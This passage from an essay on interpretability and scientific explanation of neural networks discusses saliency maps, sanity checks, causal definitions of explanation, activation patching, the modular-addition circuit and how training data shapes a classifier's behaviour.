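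Feature visualisation can still be useful without a guarantee. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance when they used visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method alongside photographs and other methods to generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The images fail Hempel and Oppenheim's truth requirement only if someone claims too much for them. It is true that a certain image activates a unit very strongly, but the further claim that the unit detects the same thing in photographs may be false.

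### Slopes as heat maps

A saliency map concerns a particular photograph, which makes it a more natural candidate for answering the output question. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so that the size of a pixel's weight indicates its importance. The score of a deep network isn't a weighted sum, but close to a given image I₀ one can approximate it by

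S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The saliency map shows the absolute value of the slope w at each pixel. For colour images, it shows the largest of the absolute values for red, green and blue. Bright pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most.

For the snow classifier the approximation is exact, and the slopes are the weights, 6.36 for snow and 1.69 for the muzzle, whatever the picture. The husky on snow and the same dog on a lawn would have identical saliency maps, even though the classifier labels the first a wolf and the second a husky. The maps also give the muzzle some importance, although it never changes the label. Saliency maps of deep networks vary from image to image, but they still show only the effects of small changes.

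This is a serious limitation if the owner wants to know what would have happened without the snow. The slope of the "wolf" probability with respect to snow is 0.51 for the short-muzzled husky but only 0.11 for a long-muzzled animal on snow, because that animal's probability is already close to 1. Removing the snow lowers the probability by 0.89 in both cases, but someone who compared the slopes would conclude that the snow mattered nearly five times as much for the husky.

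*Integrated gradients* is a later method that addresses this problem. It compares the image x with a baseline image x̄, which is often entirely black, and adds up the slopes along the straight path between them. Pixel i receives the value

(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If the baseline is the same husky without snow and S is the probability of "wolf", the method gives the snow 0.89 and the muzzle 0. That is exactly the difference the snow makes.

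The baseline serves as van Fraassen's contrast class. If the baseline is instead a long-muzzled animal on snow, the snow gets an attribution of 0 and the short muzzle gets −0.07. The first map helps to explain why the classifier output "wolf" rather than "husky", and the second why the probability was 0.911 rather than 0.982. Both maps are correct, but someone who sees only the heat map can't tell which of these differences it explains. A black image is convenient for computation, but few people who ask why a classifier called their dog a wolf want to know why its output differed from its output for a black image.

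Even with the right baseline, a heat map only marks locations in an image. If it marks the snowy ground under a dog, the network might be responding to the snow itself, to its brightness or to the lack of grass. To find out which, researchers have to change the image in several ways or examine the network.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Researchers have proposed many other saliency methods, partly because maps of raw slopes look noisy. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative slopes at certain units as the calculation works backwards through the network. The resulting maps look cleaner, but they no longer show the true slope of the score. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked whether such maps depend on the network at all.

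In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the saliency maps each time. A map that describes what the network learned should change a lot. Maps of raw slopes did, as did maps from *GradCAM*, which uses slopes at the last layer that retains positions in the image. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same maps however many layers were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised many layers, but positive and negative values no longer matched the original map.

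In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what distinguishes the classes, but guided backpropagation on images of handwritten digits still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's output. They also found that some saliency maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network.

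A saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised fails the test of relevance, because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. It may mark the dog's outline accurately, but that is no evidence that the network used the outline. Training the snow classifier on random labels would bring both its weights close to zero, so a map that still highlighted the snow would reflect the photograph rather than the classifier.

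In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images may have produced these results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even an accurate map of a random network might highlight it. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant part for the trained networks and gave clearly different maps for random ones.

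So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but for an ordinary photograph of one animal, the map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model. They conclude that the test is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed it on the new tasks.

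*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises two further objections. The first is that the test favours noisy maps. One of its similarity measures depends on whether the values in two maps rise and fall together. A map of pure noise has no such relation to any other map, so it scores very well without containing any information. The slopes in deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they passed.

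Their second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, so an accurate map should leave out the lake both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In one of these, Binder and colleagues randomised a layer and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes still resembled the originals. The objection is weaker when every layer is randomised, which Adebayo and colleagues also tried.

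Binder and colleagues compared the test with another, in which they covered parts of an image and checked whether the parts with high saliency affected the output most. On this second test, guided backpropagation clearly did better than raw slopes and integrated gradients. The two tests therefore rank the methods differently. Covering parts of the image is closer to the output question, because it tests how this output would change if the image were different. A weakness is that partly covered images may be unlike anything in the training data.

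Researchers still develop saliency methods and use Adebayo and colleagues' test, though with more caution than in 2018. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test and later variants, including one that averages the results over slightly noisy copies of the input. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies the test to a range of methods but leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check. In that study, one method's maps hardly changed after the last three layers were randomised, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. If Binder and colleagues are right that an accurate map can stay much the same after partial randomisation, passing that version of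 the test may not be necessary either.

Larger networks have not solved the problem either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that heat maps do not reliably get better at marking the right part of the image as models grow. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite the experiments of Adebayo and Geirhos as evidence that both feature visualisations and heat maps can show a compelling structure that is "only weakly tied to the model computation". They conclude more generally that researchers should ask how far a finding depends on the way it was measured.

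### Pixels that settle the label

The methods described so far start from a calculation and leave people to decide what the result explains. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) instead start from a definition of explanation that Halpern developed for causal models in general, and ask which sets of pixels satisfy it.

Their definition is relative to a set of images under consideration, such as the original photograph and all versions of it with parts covered. Some pixels, with the values they have in the photograph, explain the label if

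- giving the pixels these values produces the label in every image under consideration, whatever the other pixels are;
- whenever an image has these values and this label, at least one of the pixels belongs to an actual cause of the label, which here means a smallest group of pixels whose change would change the label;
- no smaller set of pixels meets both conditions.

At least one image under consideration must also have both the pixel values and the label.

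When all four kinds of picture are considered, the presence of snow explains the snow classifier's label "wolf". Snow is enough for the label whatever the muzzle is like, and removing the snow changes the label. Adding the short muzzle to the explanation would break the third condition. To explain the exact probability of 0.911, however, the explanation must include both the snow and the short muzzle. The definition thus excludes unnecessary premises, such as the hex on Kyburg's salt.

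The second condition looks complicated because it has to cover cases in which several things are each enough. Suppose one vote is enough to elect a candidate, and voters A and C both vote for her. If only one of them had abstained, she would still have won, so someone who changed one vote at a time would conclude that neither made a difference. On Chockler and Halpern's definition, each vote explains the result, because each is enough by itself and changing both would change the result.

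A photograph often contains several sets of features that would each be enough for a classifier to label it correctly. A classifier might label a picture "cat" because of the ears and nose, but the tail and hind paws might also have been enough, and so might the front paws and fur. Covering the ears would then leave the label unchanged. Chockler and Halpern count each of these sets as a separate explanation. A single heat map may blend the sets together, and then readers can't tell whether the label depends on all the marked parts or whether any one set would be enough.

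Conditions rarely hold without exception for real classifiers, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which have two scores, α and β. Roughly, α is the probability that the condition about actual causes holds, and β is the probability that fixing the pixels produces the label.

The definition also covers labels that report an absence, such as "no tumour" for a brain scan. Heat maps are of little use here, because a tumour could be anywhere, which makes every pixel equally important. Under the definition, however, a single pixel could score as a very good explanation, because tumours are so rare that almost any pixel is nearly always accompanied by the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern suggest taking the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring scores very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all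 the likely sites, much as a radiologist might check the suspicious regions one by one.

This definition meets the tests for answers to why-questions better than either kind of picture does. It requires true statements about the pixels, identifies difference-makers, and has consequences for every image under consideration. The set of images works much like a contrast class, since it determines which alternatives count. The definition's main difficulty is that finding exact explanations takes too much computation. Existing tools instead rank the pixels and then add them one at a time until they have enough, so an unreliable ranking could lead to a poor explanation. The tools also treat pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually depend on the same object.

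Chockler and Halpern's account of image classifiers relates the pixels directly to the output. Two networks that give every image the same label therefore have the same explanations, even if one recognises snow by its texture and the other by its colour. That may be enough to answer the owner's question about the husky. But an engineer can't use such explanations, or the table of the snow classifier's four probabilities, to predict what changing a weight would do.

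## Whether a causal account of the mechanism answers the question

To predict what changing a weight would do, an engineer needs to know the steps between the input and the output, not just what each part responds to.

Researchers often train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict some property from a network's activations, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out whether it uses the information.

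### Overwriting parts of a network

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which a researcher sets an activation to zero or another uninformative value. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and an unusually clean one, because the input, the weights and everything computed before that activation stay the same.

The result depends on the replacement value. For the short-muzzled husky, snow contributes 6.36 to the snow classifier's score. If an engineer replaces this contribution with 0, the probability of "wolf" falls from 0.911 to 0.018. Half of the training pictures show snow, so the average contribution is 3.18. Replacing the contribution with this average gives a probability of 0.30. Using 0 amounts to removing the snow from the picture, whereas using the average amounts to not telling the classifier whether there is snow.

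*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher gives a language model the prompt "The capital of France is" and stores the model's activations. The researcher then changes "France" to "Germany", and the model outputs "Berlin". Finally, the researcher runs the Germany prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the France prompt. If the model now outputs "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

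The pair of prompts determines which contrast patching helps to explain. Patching between prompts about the capitals of France and Germany helps to explain why the model output "Berlin" rather than "Paris". It is unlikely to reveal the parts that detect a question about capitals, because their activations should be much the same for both prompts. To find those parts, a researcher could pair the prompt about Germany's capital with one about its currency.

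Single units are often poor targets for such experiments because one unit in a large network commonly contributes to several features. Researchers therefore also change *directions*, which are weighted combinations of many units' activations. Millière and Buckner describe experiments on Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers found directions that indicate whether a square is empty, holds the current player's piece or holds the opponent's. When they shifted the activations so that an empty square registered as the current player's, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This intervention showed that the network uses the board state represented in its activations, whereas a probe could have shown only that the activations contain it.

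### Addition on a circle

A mechanism is easiest to assess as an explanation when researchers have described nearly all of it. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a mechanism this fully for a small transformer that performs modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 20, the sum is 120 and the answer is 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

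The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock. On a clock face, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours are 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of two o'clock. The network does something similar on a circle with 113 positions, using sines and cosines:

1. It converts the inputs a and b into cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa), cos(wₖb) and sin(wₖb), where wₖ = 2πk/113. It does this for several values of k, called frequencies.
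2. It combines these values according to two trigonometric identities:

   cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb)

   sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes

   cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b))cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b))sin(wₖc).
4. It adds up the results for all the frequencies. The answer with the highest total gets the highest probability.

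The cosine and sine of 270 degrees are 0 and −1, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities in step 2 give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle of two o'clock. In step 3, two o'clock scores 1, one and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

The network mainly uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, each step between consecutive numbers is 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps make almost a full turn. For the inputs 100 and 20, the wrong answer 15 is eight steps from the correct answer 7, so it scores 0.998 at this frequency, while 7 scores 1. With all five frequencies weighted equally, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores only 1.4.

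Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall regularly as the inputs increase. They then tested the proposed algorithm by replacing or removing parts of the computation:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 ordinary units with formulas in sines and cosines | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
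| Keep only the ten directions for the sines and cosines of those frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

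This account explains why the network answers 7 rather than 15 and how it adds in general. It can also be used to predict results in cases nobody has tried. If an engineer kept only frequencies 14 and 42, again weighted equally, 7 would score 2 and 15 would score 1.98, so the right answer would be only barely ahead. Nobody could work this out from a complete table of the network's answers. But the account does not explain the network's small remaining loss. That loss falls when researchers remove everything outside the five frequencies, so it seems to come largely from parts of the network that the algorithm leaves out.

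Other networks may add differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues found networks that use another algorithm, which they called "pizza", and networks that use several algorithms at once.

Researchers can also miss a mechanism by describing the network in the wrong terms. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks used all the frequencies rather than a few, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to an analysis suited to addition. If the modulus is prime, every nonzero remainder is a power of one fixed number, so remainders can be multiplied by adding exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same as 2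 × 4 = 8. Relabelling the inputs by their exponents showed that only a few frequencies mattered and made the algorithm clear.

### From Dallas to Austin

Nobody has described a large language model this completely, but researchers can study the steps behind a particular output. In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method for drawing these steps as *attribution graphs*. The nodes are features that researchers have labelled and grouped, and the connections show how the features affect one another and the output. The graphs describe a substitute network that imitates the model, so researchers treat them as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the model itself.

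Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model outputs "Austin". The graph shows an intermediate step, rather than a simple association between Dallas and Austin. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

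The researchers tested this by inhibiting groups of features. Inhibiting the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, and inhibiting the features that promote naming a capital made it output words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model output "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

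The swap is better evidence than removing the Texas features would have been. Almost any serious damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but damage alone would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. The result supports the claim that these features represent a state and that later parts of the model use them to select that state's capital. It doesn't rule out that a weaker, direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributes.

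The Texas step helps to explain why the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The features for naming a capital are relevant to why it output "Austin" rather than a word that is not a capital. Neither finding answers the origin question of how the model came to associate Texas with Austin. The graph covers only one prompt, so researchers would have to test others before claiming that the model usually answers questions about capitals this way.

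### Description and explanation

Biderman and colleagues complain that most work on circuits is descriptive, but they also call identifying mechanisms "precisely the causal, explanatory work that distinguishes science from description". Both statements are defensible if one separates the output question from the origin question. The trigonometric algorithm describes what the addition network computes, so it explains why the network outputs 7, but not why training produced this algorithm rather than another. Nanda and colleagues also studied how the circuit formed, but the ablations in the table would support the same conclusion about the finished network without that work.

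According to Millière and Buckner, a mechanistic explanation, unlike a redescription, shows how to change the system's behaviour. The Dallas experiment meets this standard for one output, because the researchers could make the model name a different capital by changing one of the steps.

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, also think that mechanisms explain a network's behaviour, and they recommend studying networks the way biologists study organisms. One of their examples is the image model CLIP, which was easily fooled by written labels stuck on objects. It classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. A heat map that marked the label would not explain why CLIP relied on the writing rather than the apple. Researchers found units in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake much easier to understand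 and predict.

Kästner and Crook's main example is a circuit in Inception-V1 that detects curves. It spans five layers and about 50,000 weights, but what it does can be described briefly. Simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. To check whether the units had learned only a few specific curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the same design, and it responded very similarly to the original.

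The hand-built circuit is a real counterpart to the snow classifier whose weights an engineer typed in. Nobody trained the circuit, but its design explains why it responds to curves. The experiment shows that a circuit of this design can produce the behaviour. Its responses are similar to the trained circuit's, but that alone would not prove that the two work the same way, so the researchers' study of the original weights also matters.

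Kästner and Crook hope for explanations of how whole systems work. They acknowledge that a model may have hundreds of billions of weights, but argue that patterns recur and that a useful explanation need not describe every weight. If researchers lack suitable concepts, they can invent them, as biologists have done. These arguments give researchers reason to keep looking, but the curve circuit is a small part of one image classifier, and the Dallas graph concerns one sentence. These cases show that a mechanism can explain an output, but they don't show that researchers can find one for every output that matters.

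*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes research on mechanisms as still largely qualitative, and proposes that a mathematical theory of learning could explain how the mechanisms develop. It presents such a theory as a way to support interpretability rather than replace it.

### What an intervention establishes

Even if mechanisms explain outputs, a particular experiment may not have found a mechanism. Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to propose several principles for moving from observations to mechanisms. They distinguish information merely present in a network from information the network uses, and showing that a part matters from showing what it does.

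Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of this activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a probe can decode information from a neural network's activations that the network doesn't use. To show that a network uses some information, researchers usually have to remove or change it and check whether later activations or the output change as expected.

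A successful ablation may still leave the part's role unclear. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also impairs their singing, but it later recovers. Hu and colleagues conclude that sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits and doesn't isolate what the region does. Language models can show the opposite effect. After researchers ablate attention heads, later parts of the model sometimes compensate, which makes the heads look less important than they were.

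Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part performs and working out which changes should follow. Replacing Texas with California fits this advice well, because the researchers could specify the new output in advance. Deleting the Texas features would have shown only that the output depended on them, which is still a modest answer to a why-question, comparable to the result of a drug trial.

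Explaining a mechanism also requires knowing how its parts depend on one another. In mice preparing to move, neurons in both halves of a brain region become active. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The comparison suggests that either half can sustain the preparation and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half could not have shown.

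Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of what to study, such as units or circuits, as a hypothesis, and to check which findings hold under other conditions. Their warning about measurement methods applies to interventions too, as the two ablations of the snow contribution show.

By these standards the case for the addition algorithm is unusually strong. Nanda and colleagues found the sines and cosines in the activations, showed that the network depends on them, identified the operations that combine them, and traced the connection to the output. For most larger models, researchers have evidence for only some of these claims. Hu and colleagues' principles limit what anyone may conclude from the results of interventions, but do not invalidate the results themselves.

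### Many explanations that fit

A harder problem is that several incompatible mechanisms may pass the same tests. Researchers often test a proposed algorithm by *causal abstraction*, which matches each step of the algorithm with some part of the network. Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of objects and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. If both pairs match, it outputs "yes", but if someone replaces the left pair's result with the result from an input where the left pair doesn't match, it outputs "no".

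Researchers make the corresponding replacement in the network by patching the activations they have matched with the left pair. If the network also outputs "no", the algorithm has passed that test. The share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. At 100%, the algorithm counts as an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the replacements tested.

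Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests of this kind single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network was small enough to search all its possible circuits, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

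Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether at most one is 1, then requires both. The other checks separately for "only A" and "only B", then accepts either. The researchers found 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

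Larger networks made the problem worse. As the number of units per layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of this multiplicity is expected, because a circuit counted as perfect if it was enough by itself, and several circuits can each be enough, like the votes in Chockler and Halpern's election. Testing a circuit in isolation cannot show which parts produce the output when the whole network is running. XOR also has only four input combinations, so the units can be labelled in many ways. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, although the decline stopped after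 four. An account of the addition network has to fit 12,769 pairs and 113 possible answers, which probably excludes many more alternatives, but this doesn't show that only one account fits.

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that an explanation is unique. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and a person who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept more than one explanation of it. Both XOR algorithms correctly predict the results of the replacements tested, so an engineer could rely on either for those cases. But the engineer could not claim, on this evidence, that the network computes XOR by one algorithm rather than the other.

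The objection therefore defeats many claims to have found *the* circuit for a behaviour, but it doesn't cast doubt on the result of any particular intervention. If overwriting the Texas features changes "Austin" to "Sacramento", the output depends on those features, even if several larger accounts of the model fit that result. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will solve the problem, and suggest stricter tests that also justify leaving out the rest of the model. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they showed that removing everything outside the five frequencies didn't hurt the model's performance.

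### Algorithms that fit any network

Causal abstraction has a further difficulty. A step in an algorithm rarely corresponds to a separate group of units, so researchers transform the activations into new variables, replace some of these, and transform the result back. They usually allow only linear transformations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this restriction.

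Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial without some restriction. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, every layer can still lead to any output, and the network has room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

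The reason is that a sufficiently complicated transformation can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer preserves all the information about the input, the transformation can calculate whether the left pair matches and then set the activations to values that lead to the required output. The network passes the test even though the transformation makes the comparison.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed that this can happen in practice. They used a task in which the model reads about one person giving something to another and has to supply the recipient's name. With complicated transformations, they perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights, and to two small trained models that could not do the task. With linear transformations, the match was nearly perfect only for the fully trained version of a larger model.

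A perfect score on such a test is therefore not enough to show that a network carries out an algorithm. But the theorem only guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, and allows it to be tailored to every input. When Sutter and colleagues tested a transformation on names it had not been trained on, the match became poor. Researchers can thus detect some empty explanations by testing them on new data. Biderman and colleagues similarly demand that interpretations predict behaviour on data unlike the data used to find them.

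This objection applies much less to the addition algorithm. The transformation into sines and cosines is a standard linear one, and nobody trained it to produce the right answers. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies after examining the network, but five numbers can encode little of a calculation. They could also find the frequencies in the weights.

Researchers who consider only linear transformations may miss something that a network represents in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues advise using this restriction when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, but they offer no general way to establish this. Sometimes a better choice of variables makes a linear description possible. Researchers who looked for black and white pieces in Othello-GPT concluded that it represented the board non-linearly. Others later looked for the current player's and the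 opponent's pieces instead, and found that a linear description worked very well.

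## When an account of training explains behaviour

An account of training explains a behaviour only if it picks out the features of the training that made a difference to that behaviour. Suppose the owner of the husky asks why the snow classifier output "wolf", and someone replies that training made it that way. This is equally true of every other output, including the correct ones. The reply fails the test of contrast because it contains nothing that separates "wolf" from "husky". It also doesn't indicate what the classifier would have done after different training.

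### A hundred lines of code

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that training is the part people understand best. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and students learn in class how those lines work. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. The code is also more useful, because someone who has the network's layout, loss and learning rule can adapt them to new problems, while the weights are of little use beyond the task they perform.

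The argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go perfectly. Lillicrap and Kording think that after a Go player has learned any reasonable number of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. A program that plays Go very well must therefore store a great deal, and anyone who followed a short summary of it would play badly.

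They expect the same of networks that recognise objects, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from other facts. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not understand even the compressed networks.

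But the same 100 lines of code can train a network on any set of pictures, so they cannot explain why one network relies on snow and another doesn't. That difference often comes from the data. Lillicrap and Kording divide the origins of a network into compact principles and data, and they say that nobody can communicate the data in a straightforward way. If the data have no short description, an account of training that includes them may be as hard to grasp as the weights.

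Someone can understand the training code without knowing what it will produce. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, nothing about the learning process is hidden, but the data, architecture and learning rule interact in such complex ways that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error. The theory the paper predicts would mostly describe coarse averages, as physicists do when they describe a gas by its temperature. Such a theory could explain a lot about training without explaining why a particular network mislabelled a particular picture of a dog.

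Lillicrap and Kording allowed that someone might eventually find a compact description of trained networks. They suggested that a useful one would let programmers write a powerful network without training it. Researchers have since come close to this for small parts of networks. The algorithm for modular addition takes four steps, and the curve circuit still worked when a researcher set its weights by hand. Nobody has done this for a whole language model, so Lillicrap and Kording's 2019 pessimism still seems reasonable for complete networks. But the owner of the husky needs a description only of what made the difference to the label.

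### Retraining the snow classifier

Suppose an engineer retrains the snow classifier on the alternative training set, in which 500 pictures of each animal show snow and nothing else differs. At the first step, the slope for the snow weight is

(−0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 500) / 2,000 = 0.

In the original training, the slope for the snow weight was −0.23. The slope for the muzzle weight is still −0.10. Over the next steps, the snow weight dips slightly below zero while the bias settles, then returns to zero. Of the 1,000 short-muzzled animals in the new pictures, 300 are wolves, so the classifier ends up giving every short-muzzled animal a 0.30 probability of being a wolf, with or without snow. The husky's probability of being a wolf falls from 0.911 to 0.30, so the classifier now labels it correctly.

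The engineer changed only how often snow appeared with each animal, so this must have made the difference. The original classifier therefore relies on snow because snow was much more common in the wolf pictures. This explanation passes the tests that the first reply failed. It distinguishes the actual classifier from one that ignores snow, and the formula for the snow weight extends it to any other proportions of snowy pictures. To explain why the classifier labelled this husky "wolf", we must add that the photograph shows snow.

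The explanation also leaves out parts of the training that made no difference. Halving the learning rate would have slowed training, but the classifier would have ended with the same weights. Different starting weights would not have mattered either, because the loss has a single lowest point. A complete log of the training run would include the learning rate and starting weights anyway, just as the complete calculation of the husky's score includes the muzzle weight.

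Nobody has a formula for deriving a large network's behaviour from its training data. Biderman and colleagues describe an image generator whose developers want the share of women it shows in each profession to match American labour statistics. Matching that share in the training pictures is not enough, and no current training method achieves the goal. Researchers who want to know how a feature of training affects a large network usually have to change that feature and observe the result.

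### Grammar in a language model

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If "nests" is hidden in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head may focus on "ugly" and another on "builds". Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. Chen and colleagues considered the damage weak evidence that the model needs the heads for grammar, since a network may fail to recover from losing a part it doesn't truly rely on.

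They first watched the specialised heads form in three training runs with different random seeds. In each run, the heads appeared abruptly at about the same point, during a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the models began to do much better on a grammar test made up of pairs of sentences. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, and a model is correct if it gives that one the higher probability. Guessing would score 0.50.

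The order of events suggests that the heads made the improvement possible, but both could have had a common cause. So Chen and colleagues intervened by adding a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

L₀ is the usual loss for hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words of a pair. A positive λ penalises attention to grammatical neighbours, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

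| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, the model's grammar never improved abruptly. This is good evidence that the specialised heads contribute to the model's grammar. But rewarding them did not improve the grammar score and made the model much worse at predicting hidden words. The penalised model still scored well above chance on grammar, and Chen and colleagues think it eventually developed other ways to represent some of it.

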